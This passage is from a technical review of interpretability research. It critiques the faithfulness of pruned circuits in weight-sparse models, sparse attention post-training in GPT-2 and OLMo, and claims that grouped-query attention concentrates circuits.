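Drori changed the answers in the pronoun task so that a sentence about a boy should continue with "is", as in "when leo went to the woods, is", and a sentence about a girl with "when". The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required answer more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes, so a circuit for the nonsense task is harder to find, but one with 30 nodes would still look like a real finding.

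In the full model, the head that handles pronouns attends strongly to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the same head attends equally to every token. It still works because its remaining value channels respond almost only to names. An auditor who read this circuit would wrongly conclude that the head doesn't attend selectively in the full model.

Some nodes behave differently in a pruned circuit than in the full model. One node detects questions in the circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't depend on whether the sentence is a question. Another tracks the gender of the first name only after pruning. A third node changes less. It is negative on female names in the circuit and positive on male names in the full model, so it separates the genders in both, and a constant shift on names would account for the difference.

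The test with the most serious consequences for an audit showed that a circuit can fail on slightly different sentences. In the two-name task, the correct pronoun matches the first name's gender. Drori pruned only on sentences in which the two names had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite the second name's.

| Sentence | Match the first name | Oppose the second name |
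|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged … | him | him |
| when leo went to the shop, alex urged … | him | her |

The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when the names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs used only the second rule and were almost always wrong on sentences that the full model handled well. Other runs with the same settings found the first rule, so an auditor who pruned once could get either explanation.

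### How normalisation helps a bad circuit

Layer normalisation causes part of the problem because it magnifies small vectors, as it did in the SoLU models. Removing most of a model's nodes makes the residual stream vector much shorter, and the final normalisation scales up what remains.

Suppose the final vector has one entry that favours the right answer and one that represents everything else. In the full model the vector is (1, 10), and in the pruned model it is (0.2, 0.1). Scaled to length 1, these become (0.10, 0.995) and (0.89, 0.45). The entry for the right answer is a fifth as large in the pruned model as in the full model before scaling, but about nine times as large after it. Nodes with a minor role in the full model can therefore appear to do the task alone.

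To prevent this, Drori recorded the factor by which each normalisation divides in the full model and used the same factors in the circuit. With these fixed factors, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They did better on sentences with two names of the same gender in the wider of the two models tested, but worse in the narrower one. Drori considers fixed factors the right choice in principle, but they evidently don't solve the whole problem. The narrower model's result might also be due to an unlucky choice of pruning settings, which were the same for all 100 runs.

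Zhang uses a gentler correction, which prevents each normalisation from dividing by less than it does in the full model. This stops the magnification but still lets the divisor rise. Without the correction, the circuits in Zhang's heavily pruned models appeared smaller than they were.

### What the failures say about the original circuits

Gao and colleagues anticipated some of this criticism. They acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps activations that should be equivalent under the explanation and replaces those that should be irrelevant with values from random training text. They argue that freezing nodes at their averages is still reasonable, since pushing a model into an abnormal state should hurt its performance much more often than improve it.

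That argument would hold if someone froze the nodes at random. But pruning searches for combinations that help, however rare, and Drori's nonsense task is one example of what it can find. Showing that the full model fails without the circuit's nodes isn't enough either, because a node can be important in the full model and still do a different job there than in the circuit.

Gao and colleagues have a good reason for preferring their method to activation patching between paired prompts. In the variable-type task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching would miss the nodes that carry the name from place to place. Freezing nodes at their averages over all training text reveals those nodes.

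The failures Drori reports all come from circuits found with zero ablation. Drori thinks mean ablation might have found more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. The failures therefore don't prove that the circuits in the original paper are wrong. The bracket circuit seems the most reliable, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict errors and then found them in the unpruned model. The 16-fold difference is more open to doubt, because it averages over 20 tasks, most of which nobody checked by hand, and the dense circuits came from the same kind of search.

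Drori blames the pruning algorithm and doesn't draw a conclusion about sparse training. Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

### Letting an opponent choose the ablations

A commenter on Drori's post had seen similar failures with another method, which splits a model's weights into simple components. The commenter thinks the failures occur because complete ablation lets the search discard important nodes whose effects happen to cancel out. If two discarded nodes add 4 and −4 to the score of the right answer, removing both leaves the score unchanged, so the circuit seems to work without them.

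The commenter proposes removing random subsets of the discarded nodes, or letting an adversary choose the subset whose removal does the most damage. In the example, removing only the node that adds 4 would lower the score by 4 and show that the circuit depends on the pair. A circuit would pass only if the nodes it leaves out are irrelevant in every combination the adversary tries. The commenter adds that there would then be no need to fix the normalisation factors.

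An unrestricted adversary could also break a correct circuit by exploiting small random effects in particular inputs, so the commenter's group makes it choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of texts. To rule out an influence, an auditor needs to know whether the omitted parts could matter. This test comes closer to checking that than the original one, which only finds one setting in which they don't.

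### Testing one weight at a time

Another way to avoid these problems is not to prune at all. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, ask whether a person could describe when a single weight matters, across the full range of training text. They use an automated procedure:

1. Set one weight to zero, run the model on a large sample of text, and find the positions where its predictions change most.
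2. Show these positions to a language model, which writes a short test in Python for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is a digit".
3. Restore the weight only where the test is true, and measure how much of the damage this repairs. Then restore it only where the test is false.
4. Check the test on text that the language model hasn't seen.

A weight counts as interpretable if restoring it where the test is true repairs at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else repairs at most 25%. The test must be true at no more than half of positions, which rules out tests that are true almost everywhere. For one weight in the sparse Python model, the test was whether the token is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight at those tokens repaired all of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repaired none.

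Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied this method to OpenAI's sparse Python model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, a small public dense model. They report that 17–35% of nonzero weights in the sparse models were interpretable, compared with 5–9% in the dense ones. They later put the range for the sparse models at 12–31%. When they also required a weight's score to stay consistent across repeated samples of text, the interpretable share in the dense models fell to almost zero.

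Drori's dense model is a more useful control than Pythia because it was trained on the same stories as the sparse model, whereas Pythia differs in training text and size as well as density. The scores were also more consistent in the sparse models. Across ten separate samples of text, 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted, compared with 47% in Pythia, where much of what looked interpretable depended on the choice of sample.

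The percentages depend on which language model writes the tests and how much text a test can use. Changing the language model moved them by up to about 30 points, although the sparse models always did better. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best test based on the current token alone scored −0.98, below the 0.75 needed to pass. A test that could also use up to eight earlier tokens scored 0.83, because it could check whether a string was still open.

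Examining individual weights can correct a label that fits a neuron only loosely. For example, one neuron in the Python model seems to detect numbers, but its nine nonzero input weights turned out to have separate conditions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. An auditor could examine nine weights this way, but hardly the thousands that feed a neuron in a large dense model.

This partly answers Drori's criticism. Each test changes one weight and leaves the rest of the model running, so the vector entering the final normalisation hardly shrinks. It also doesn't search over thousands of switches, which could produce a false circuit. The tests also have to work on new text. The advantage of sparse models therefore doesn't depend on the pruning algorithm that Drori criticised.

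It doesn't validate the pruned circuits, though. Knowing that a weight matters at the word "import" doesn't explain what it computes there or which other weights it works with, and a circuit is meant to specify both. At least 65% of the nonzero weights have no description that passes the test. Some may have a meaning that a short test on nearby tokens can't express, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, while others have effects too small to measure reliably.

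Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that a zero weight needs no explanation, so most of a sparse model's parameters are accounted for. That is true of each missing connection, but information flows through the nonzero weights, which are still unexplained. Removing one weight at a time can also miss backups, such as the second copy of the depth signal in the bracket model.

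## Making a trained model's attention sparse

Developers have to train weight-sparse models from scratch, so the method doesn't help with existing models. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from a trained model instead. They continue its training with a penalty on attention edges until each head reads from very few tokens, while requiring the model to predict text about as well as before. A later revision is titled *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*.

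In a toy experiment, two transformers, each with four layers and one head per layer, learned to add two-digit numbers. In the ordinary one, information about every digit spread over all the positions. The other was trained with a penalty on each attention edge, and its attention maps look like addition on paper. In the first layer, each digit of the answer attends to the two digits to be added, and in the second it attends to the carry, but only if there is one.

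### A gate on every edge

The method's gates come from *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024), a model that predicts how objects in a scene will move. Penalising ordinary softmax weights would only make them small, and small weights are hard to interpret. As *SPARTAN* points out, a head can use a token as long as its weight isn't zero. The tokens that matter don't necessarily have the largest weights, so applying a cutoff to the weights can keep irrelevant edges and drop necessary ones.

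Draye and colleagues therefore give every edge a gate that is either open (1) or closed (0). For a query at position i and a key at position j, the gate is a random draw:

A_ij = 1 with probability σ(q_i · k_j), and 0 otherwise

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The head then computes

[A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ / √d)] V

where ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. Training uses the gradient of a smooth approximation, as with the switches in the pruning of weight-sparse models.

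Take "Mary met John" again, with invented dot products for the query at "John" and 64 entries per query and key, as in GPT-2.

| Token | Query · key | Chance that the gate opens | Softmax weight | Weight after gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 8 | 99.97% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| met | −8 | 0.03% | 0.11 | 0 |
| John | −16 | almost none | 0.04 | 0 |

The gates use the queries and keys the model already has, so they add no parameters and the trained weights load unchanged. Some gates start closed, which makes predictions worse at first, but the models recovered within a small number of training steps.

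The remaining weights don't have to sum to 1, so all of a head's gates can close, in which case it outputs nothing. This can't happen with softmax or sparsemax, but it happens in many heads of the sparse GPT-2.

An auditor can't rule out a token's influence just because its gate is closed, since the softmax still includes that token when it divides by the total. Suppose a different verb replaces "met" and its dot product falls from −8 to −24. Its gate stays closed, but the weight on "Mary" rises from 0.84 to 0.94. The closed gate blocks the token's content, but unlike a token excluded by sparsemax, the token can still change how strongly the head reads the others. Taking the softmax over only the open edges would fix this, but a head with any open gate would then have to spread its full weight over those edges.

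### Letting the loss set the penalty

With a fixed penalty, someone has to guess its strength. If it is too weak, most edges survive, and if it is too strong, predictions suffer. Lei and colleagues found that a high penalty could leave their model with no connections at all. Both groups therefore fix the acceptable loss instead and let training find the strength:

minimise Σ_l E|A_l| subject to CE ≤ τ

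Here E|A_l| is the expected number of open gates in layer l, which is the sum of the gates' opening probabilities. CE is the ordinary next-token loss, and τ is the highest loss allowed. To solve this, they introduce a multiplier λ and train on

Σ_l E|A_l| + λ(CE − τ)

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this expression and adjusts λ to increase it. λ grows when the loss is above τ, which puts more emphasis on better prediction, and shrinks when the loss is below τ, which shifts the emphasis back to closing gates.

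The scheme comes from *Taming VAEs* (Rezende and Viola, 2018), which used it to balance image quality against compression in image-generating networks. In that version, each step multiplies λ by an exponential of the recent gap between the loss and its target. If the loss stays 0.1 above the target for ten steps, and the rate is 1, λ grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If the loss then stays 0.1 below the target for ten steps, λ returns to its starting value. The adjustment also protects the model when its loss suddenly rises. When this happened to one of Draye and colleagues' models after about 100,000 steps, the pressure towards sparsity eased automatically until the model had recovered.

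GPT-2 ended with 0.22% of its attention edges open, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. This increase means the model gives the correct next token about 4% less probability than before, a small drop compared with most of the designs discussed so far. An earlier version of the paper reports a similar share of open edges for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

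The additional training was essential. In that earlier version, Draye and colleagues also kept only the strongest few edges for each token in the dense models, without retraining, and predictions got much worse. Dense models use many of their weak edges, and the sparse models must have learned to predict without them.

### From percentages to edges

The two percentages are similar, but the models process texts of very different lengths. With the causal mask, each head has n(n + 1)/2 possible edges for a text of n tokens.

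| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in a text | 64 | 512 |
| Heads | 144 | 1,024 |
| Possible edges per head | 2,080 | 131,328 |
| Share open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Open edges per head | about 5 | about 580 |
| Open edges in the whole model | about 660 | about 590,000 |

Draye and colleagues don't say whether their percentages include the pairs that the causal mask blocks. If the percentages do include them, the numbers of open edges are about twice as high.

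An auditor could look through 660 edges in an afternoon. But 590,000 edges is only about 19% fewer than the 727,200 in an ordinary GPT-2 on a 100-token prompt.

The percentage of open edges also makes OLMo's attention look much more selective than it is. If each position read exactly one token in every head, 3.1% of the edges would be open in a 64-token text, but only 0.39% in a 512-token text. The sparse GPT-2 has far fewer open edges than that, with one for every 14 positions in a head, while OLMo has slightly more than one per position. Across all the heads in a layer, a position has on average about 36 open edges in OLMo and fewer than one in GPT-2.

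This matters most for indirect routes. Lei and colleagues took them into account by penalising whole paths. If A¹ and A² hold the open gates of two layers, and I is the identity matrix, which represents a token's own residual stream, then the entries of

(A² + I)(A¹ + I)

count the paths between each pair of tokens. The indirect route from "Mary" through "met" to "John", for instance, adds 1 to the entry for "John" and "Mary".

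The language-model version adds up the gates layer by layer and doesn't penalise paths. An auditor can multiply the matrices afterwards to count paths, and in the sparse GPT-2 this might show that many tokens had no route to the answer. With 36 edges per position in each of OLMo's 32 layers, most earlier tokens probably have some route. Closed edges still affect the softmax total, so a count of zero doesn't strictly guarantee that a token had no influence.

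### Are the surviving edges the right ones?

A sparse attention map is only useful if the edges left in it reflect real dependencies. Lei and colleagues checked this in simulations where they knew which objects affected which. They counted how many edges would have to change to turn the learned graph into the true one. In a version of the video game Pong, the sparse model's graph was off by 1.5 edges on average and an ordinary transformer's by 6.4, and in a physics simulation with balls, walls and ladders, the numbers were 1.2 and 6.3. The ordinary transformer's results use the cutoff that made its graph most accurate. The sparse model's predictions were at least as accurate in both simulations.

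In real traffic, the only reference was people's subjective judgement of which vehicles mattered. The sparse model differed from those judgements by 6.8 edges and the ordinary model by 10.6. The sparse model's predictions also changed much less when the researchers removed objects that shouldn't matter.

This is good evidence that the penalty can find true dependencies, but the conditions were favourable. Each token represented one object, which the researchers had separated from the rest of the scene in advance. In a language model, each position soon mixes information from several words, which was Meister and colleagues' objection to sparsemax. Also, nobody has a list of the true dependencies in a sentence.

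### Smaller circuits, prompt by prompt

Draye and colleagues therefore tested the language models on tasks that researchers had already studied in dense models. These included indirect object identification and a task called greater-than, which uses sentences such as "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", where the next two digits should be 64 or more. The team also tested OLMo on completing a docstring, a programmer's description of a function's arguments. They ranked the heads by importance using activation patching, kept the highest-ranked ones, froze the rest and counted how many heads it took to recover 90% of the model's preference for the right answer.

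The number of heads differed most on a copying task, where the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 and the dense one needed 61. On the other tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

The edge counts overstate the method's benefit, as they do in weight-sparse models, because closing more than 99% of the gates will shrink almost any list of important edges. The head counts better measure how many parts an auditor has to understand, and they fall only modestly, since a factor of 1.4 would reduce 60 heads to 43.

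These figures also come from ranking the heads separately for each prompt. An auditor would rather have one circuit for the whole task, and when Draye and colleagues ranked the heads by their average importance over many prompts, the sparse models usually still needed fewer heads. The exception was greater-than in GPT-2, where the sparse model needed more heads than the dense one. They suspect that it uses different circuits for different prompts of the same task. If so, the penalty has simplified the explanation of each prompt by complicating the explanation of the whole task. The penalty can lead to this because it counts the edges open on each text, whether or not they are the same edges every time.

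The results also depend on how the other heads are frozen. Draye and colleagues chose the type of ablation that gave the smallest circuit. In the earlier version of the paper, this meant fixing heads at their average output in the dense models and at zero in the sparse ones. Zero is less arbitrary here than usual because heads in the sparse model often output zero, so later layers received that value during training. But the smallest circuit isn't necessarily the most faithful, and *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* shows that pruning can find circuits the full model doesn't use. Draye and colleagues' method is less likely to do this because it ranks heads one at a time instead of searching for a combination that happens to work. Still, they didn't use their circuits to predict new errors, whereas Gao and colleagues did so with the bracket counter.

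### From "large" to "small"

Sparse attention might be more useful combined with transcoders. In an attribution graph, a feature at one word can influence a feature at another only through attention, but the usual method takes the attention pattern as given. The graph therefore shows the influence but not which heads carried it or why they attended there. In a dense model, a single connection in the graph may run through many heads.

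Draye and colleagues trained a transcoder for the sparse GPT-2 whose features can contribute to every later MLP layer as well as their own. They then gave the model the prompt `The opposite of "large" is "`, which it should continue with "small". The graph had 459 active features, and pruning reduced these to 82. Most of them fell into four groups:

- features for opposition and comparison, mainly at the word "opposite"
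- features for size, mainly at the word "large"
- features for text inside quotation marks
- the answer itself, with a few features that activate just before "small" or related words

Only a few heads carried information from "large" to the last position, and they attended almost exclusively to "large". Draye and colleagues then examined which features caused one head in the ninth layer to attend there. At "large", the features for size and for opposition made the key match the query. The head's output-value part then converted the representation of "large" into one close to that of "small". They report that the same analysis of the dense model takes a lot of computation and gives a much more complicated circuit.

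This explains both where the head reads and why, which an attention map alone can't do. However, it covers only one prompt, and some features fit their groups less neatly than the summary suggests. One feature in the opposition group responds to the word "wider" in phrases such as "the wider region", and one in the size group responds to "full of". The graph also has a replacement score of 0.82, so about 18% of the influence on the answer passes through errors in the transcoder's reconstruction rather than through features that anyone can label.

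Draye and colleagues conclude that the heads "implement the routing step" rather than merely correlate with the answer. The graph doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it describes a substitute network whose attention patterns are held fixed. The sparse model makes a direct test unusually easy. An auditor could close the gates between "large" and the last position, leave everything else running, and see whether the model still prefers "small".

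### What the gates leave alone

The penalty applies only to attention, so the MLPs remain as dense as before. The extra training also changed the MLPs. All of GPT-2's weights were trainable, and in OLMo the researchers adjusted the MLP matrices along with those of the attention heads. The models could therefore have moved computation from attention into the MLPs.

The circuit experiments couldn't detect this because they count heads and edges without measuring how much each one carries. A better test would train the same kind of transcoder on the dense and the sparse GPT-2, then compare how many features it takes to explain each model's behavior on the same prompts at the same reconstruction error.

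Draye and colleagues limit their claim to the level of circuits and warn against treating sparse circuits as "complete explanations". They suggest combining their method with sparse weights or with training that limits superposition. They leave open how well it would work on tasks that need very dense or long-range attention. In principle, a model needs only a few edges to copy a phrase or identify a name. It is less clear that so few would be enough to summarise a long argument or compare the tone of two letters, tasks that are closer to the behaviour auditors worry about.

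### Whether the retrained model explains the original

Barez and colleagues say in their survey that the main limitation of attention-sparse training is that it requires fine-tuning a trained language model. The amount of compute is tolerable, at about two weeks on one GPU for GPT-2 and on eight GPUs for OLMo. A more serious problem for an audit is that fine-tuning produces a different model. GPT-2 went through 1.2 million more training steps, enough for new mechanisms to replace old ones.

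Draye and colleagues found that the circuits of the dense and sparse versions shared 40–50% of their heads but only 5–10% of their edges. This doesn't strongly support their description of the extra training as a "cleaning" step that reorganises a model's information flow, which implies that the sparse circuit is the dense one with unnecessary parts removed. Even the overlap in heads may not mean much. The dense GPT-2 uses 61 of its 144 heads for copying, so on average about 42% of nine heads picked at random would be in the dense circuit.

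In the addition example, we wouldn't expect the sparse network's attention maps to explain how the ordinary network adds, because the two learned separately. A model that starts from the original's weights is more likely to resemble it, but that still needs evidence.

A sparse model can have a similar average loss to the original and still behave differently in rare cases. OLMo's loss was allowed to rise by 0.04 on average. Suppose the extra training cut the probability of the right token to about 1/150 of its former value in certain places. This would add about 5 units of loss each time, so it could happen on 0.8% of all tokens within the permitted margin. A hidden flaw that shows up once in 10,000 prompts could disappear during the extra training, or start working through different heads, without visibly affecting the loss. An auditor who examined the sparse model could then wrongly conclude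 that the original was sound.

The sparse model can still be a good source of hypotheses about the original dense model. If the sparse model identifies a subject by using a certain head to attend to a certain word, an auditor can patch the same head in the dense model and see whether the answer changes in the same way. Each explanation has to pass its own test, and backup heads and diffuse attention in the dense model make the results harder to interpret, so this testing offsets some of the effort that sparsity saved.

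The problem disappears if developers deploy the sparse model itself, because the auditor then inspects the network that people use. This is more realistic than for weight-sparse models because the loss is so close to the original's. But GPT-2 and OLMo-7B are base models, which only predict text, and developers train most deployed models further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Sparsifying such a model on ordinary text could weaken those behaviours. Draye and colleagues propose applying the penalty during reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning instead, so the model would become sparse while it learns the behaviour an auditor wants to inspect.

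## Grouped-query attention: a constraint adopted for efficiency

Grouped-query attention makes several attention heads share one set of keys and values. This saves developers money, whereas sparse weights and sparse attention require extra training. According to *PeekKV* (2026), most models with downloadable weights now use grouped-query attention, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen. A preprint from May 2026 claims that it also helps auditors, although its designers didn't intend it to, by concentrating each behaviour in far fewer heads.

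### Several queries, one set of keys and values

With grouped-query attention, each head has its own query and output matrices but shares its key and value matrices with the other heads in its group. In Llama 3.1-8B, the example in *QK-Wanda* (2026), each layer has 32 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values, so four query heads share each set.

The heads in a group can still attend to different tokens. In "Mary met John", one head's query can match the key for "Mary" while another's matches the key for "John". But the heads all copy from the same value vector for each token. If the shared value matrix discards a name's gender, no head in the group can pass it on. This holds for any prompt, although a head in another group may still carry the information.

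Developers share keys and values to speed up text generation. A model that writes one token at a time stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens and reloads them at every step, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) converted Google's trained T5 XXL model by averaging the key and value matrices within each group, then continuing training for 5% of the original number of steps. The scores below are averages over summarisation, translation and question answering.

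| Model | Seconds per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| T5 XXL, separate keys and values | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| T5 XXL, eight groups | 0.28 | 47.1 |
| T5 XXL, one set for all heads | 0.24 | 46.6 |
| T5 Large (smaller), separate keys and values | 0.37 | 46.0 |

With eight groups, the model ran about five times as fast and lost almost no quality. None of the constraints in the preceding sections has a similar benefit.

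### Twenty-two heads against six

Many researchers expect circuits to become harder to find as models grow, although earlier evidence from a 70-billion-parameter model was mixed. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the type of attention matters more than size. He compared three Pythia models, in which each head has its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The models ranged from 160 million to 7 billion parameters.

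He tested indirect object identification, induction on random tokens, and recall of facts such as the capital of France. For each behaviour, he removed heads one at a time in order of importance, by setting their values to zero, until the model lost 80% of its performance. He ran the recall test twice, once with all the facts a model knew and once with only those that every model in its family knew.

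| Model | Indirect objects | Induction | Facts the model knew | Facts the family shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

At about 1.5 billion parameters, it took 22 removals to break induction in Pythia and 6 in Qwen. For shared facts, it took 50 in Pythia and 1 in Qwen. Venkatesh concludes that architecture "predicts circuit geometry more reliably than scale" and that large deployed models may be easier to analyse than people assume.

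The difference is much smaller for indirect objects, where Pythia needed only two to five removals. Venkatesh's summary gives Pythia's range as 4 to 135, which leaves out the counts of 2 and 3. Size also seems to matter in Pythia. On the facts each model knew, the count fell from 135 to 4 as the models grew, so the largest Pythia's count differed from Qwen's by only three. The models knew different facts, so size may not fully explain the drop. Still, this result fits badly with the preprint's title. The smallest Pythia couldn't do the induction task, so its count there doesn't measure how concentrated its circuit is.

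The preprint is also inconsistent about Qwen2.5-0.5B. Its table gives one removal for factual recall, but the text says the model needed eight. Venkatesh describes a "phase transition" between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, above which factual recall collapses to a single bottleneck. If the table is right, the number of removals stayed the same between those sizes, and only the location of the most important head changed, from layer 4 to layer 0. Either way, three model sizes are too few to distinguish a sudden transition from a gradual one.

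### Six models but only two families

Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizers and training recipes as well as attention, as Venkatesh acknowledges. He also gave them different prompts for the factual task, with plain sentences for Pythia to complete and a question-and-answer format for Qwen. Any of these differences could affect how many heads a behaviour depends on. Testing three sizes from each family doesn't rule this out, because the same differences recur at every size.

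Venkatesh says that separating these causes would require matched models, trained with and without sharing. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) compares 1.2-billion-parameter models with different numbers of query heads and key-value sets, but only on loss. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of circuits in such models.

This experiment would take fairly little compute with the conversion method that Ainslie and colleagues used. Researchers could make two copies of Pythia-1.4B, merge the keys and values in one, and train both on the same data for another 5% of the original steps. If sharing concentrates circuits, the merged copy should need fewer removals. A negative result would be less informative, because the merged copy might keep circuits it had learned before the conversion. Training both models from scratch would avoid this problem but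 take far more compute.

*Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) makes a similar claim about multi-head latent attention, a design from DeepSeek in which all heads compute their keys and values from one compressed vector per token. In a model with 114 million parameters, all five induction heads they found were in one of the 24 layers, whereas Olsson and colleagues had found induction heads in several layers of ordinary transformers. S and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only one model and had no matched baseline. The five heads had induction scores of only 0.19 to 0.25, meaning that at most about a quarter of their attention went where an induction head's should.

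### What counts as removing one head

Zeroing a value vector in Pythia disables one query head. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it disables all six query heads that share the vector, and in the 0.5B and 7B models it disables seven. In the preprint's ranking, the five most important heads for indirect objects in Qwen2.5-1.5B are heads 6 to 10 in layer 0. These all belong to the same group, so the ranking lists one removal five times.

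Counting the disabled query heads changes the comparison at 1.5 billion parameters.

| Behaviour | Pythia-1.4B (384 query heads) | Qwen2.5-1.5B (336 query heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 2 | 6 |
| Induction | 22 | up to 36 |
| Facts the family shared | 50 | 6 |

The induction figure for Qwen depends on whether the six removals were in different groups. If they were, they disabled 36 query heads, compared with 22 in Pythia. They also removed six of Qwen's 56 key-value sets, or 11%, whereas 22 heads are 6% of Pythia's total. Qwen still has the smaller circuit on shared facts, but Pythia has the smaller one on indirect objects. Pythia's is also smaller on the facts that the largest models knew, where Pythia-6.9B lost four heads and Qwen2.5-7B lost seven.

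Removing query heads individually would be fairer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) did this in six models with grouped-query attention. It replaced a head's query with its average and left the shared keys and values alone, so the other heads in the group could work normally. The models had to answer questions using a fact hidden in a long text, and could not copy the answer word for word. In Qwen3-8B, removing the five highest-ranked heads lowered the score from 0.401 to 0.321, a loss of only 20%, while removing 50 lowered it to zero.

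Other evidence is more favourable to concentration. *HydraHead* (2026) reports that removing about 1% of Qwen3-1.7B's 448 query heads was enough to make retrieval collapse, while removing random heads did much less damage. But the important heads were scattered over many layers, and the paper didn't compare the model with one that doesn't share keys and values.

Heads may also be the wrong unit for Pythia. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found that deleting a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream destroyed 82–96% of induction ability in six models, including Pythia-6.9B, the model in which Venkatesh had to remove 28 heads. Its induction circuit is therefore spread over many heads but relies on very few directions, so an auditor could call it diffuse or concentrated depending on whether they removed heads or directions.

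### Damage to the first layer

The largest effects come from layer 0, the first layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same key-value set in this layer is the most important for both identifying indirect objects and recalling facts, and removing it reduced factual accuracy to 1.7%. Qwen2.5-7B also has a single set in layer 0 that is the most important for both tasks.

Two unrelated behaviours could really share a component, but the removal could also have broken the model in general. Tokens first exchange information in layer 0, so every later layer depends on what happens there. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes that models begin by using nearby text to turn raw tokens into richer representations. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traces part of this process in twelve models, where early layers combine pieces of words into whole words.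 In Llama 2-7B, the attention step that mattered most was in the second layer, so this finding doesn't identify what layer 0 does in Qwen, but it does show how early damage could impair many tasks at once.

As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from the middle of the model. This did no damage, which he takes as confirmation that the effect is specific to the circuit. But it shows only that some heads are dispensable. Removing a head that every task needs would also do more damage than removing a dispensable one.

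A better control would remove the same key-value set in layer 0 and measure the loss on ordinary text and performance on unrelated tasks such as arithmetic. If performance fell sharply everywhere, that would mean the removal had damaged the model in general. If it fell only on the indirect-object and factual tasks, Venkatesh's interpretation would be much stronger. Gema and colleagues ran this kind of check on their retrieval heads. Removing the heads left arithmetic and the recall of memorised facts close to normal, so the damage was specific to retrieving information from the text.

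Induction would be another useful test, but the existing results don't show whether it still works without the critical set in layer 0. Venkatesh ranked the heads for that task by how much attention they paid to the relevant token, and Qwen's highest-scoring heads were in the middle and later layers.

It would also help to repeat the removals with mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average. Zeroing a head that adds nearly the same vector on every input can do a lot of damage even though the head carries no information about the prompt. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes this problem and uses mean ablation to check the first layer of a small model trained on number sequences. Mean-ablating that layer's heads raised the error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so their outputs hardly depended on the input.

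After the removal, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the wrong name a logit 1.03 higher than the right one, making it about 2.8 times as likely. Venkatesh treats this reversal as a sign of how completely the circuit depends on the removed component. But the wrong name also appears twice in the sentence, and a damaged model might simply favour whichever name appears more often, so the reversal doesn't settle the matter either.

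General breakage could also explain why Qwen's circuits look stable. Venkatesh found the same top heads for easy and hard facts in Qwen but different ones in Pythia, and suggests that safety monitors would work more consistently on Qwen. If the model needs the component in layer 0 for every prompt, that component will rank at the top for both easy and hard facts. A monitor that tracked it would then probably not be able to distinguish one behaviour from another.

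### A bottleneck without a mechanism

If the better controls supported Venkatesh's claim that one key-value set is essential to identifying indirect objects but not to most other tasks, an auditor would have a good place to start. They could examine six query heads in one layer before the other 330, and could disable the behaviour with one intervention.

Researchers still wouldn't know how the model finds the answer. Venkatesh writes that "a single head carries the circuit", but a head in layer 0 can't do this task alone. Its input is only the tokens, so nothing at the position of "John" indicates that the name appears elsewhere. Later components have to complete the task, so the model would probably fail if researchers kept this head and froze the others at their averages.

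The 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small is much less concentrated than the Qwen result but explains far more, and it led to a correct prediction about new sentences. The Qwen result predicts that removing a component will hurt performance, but Venkatesh found the component by that same test. An auditor would still need to learn which tokens the six heads attend to, what they write, and which later components use their output.

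### An algebraic relation between heads that share values

*Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention* (Feng and Li, September 2026) identifies a more exact consequence of sharing, in the weights themselves. The paper studies each head's output-value matrix. In a group with a shared value matrix V, head j's output-value matrix is T_j = O_j V, where O_j is the head's own output matrix.

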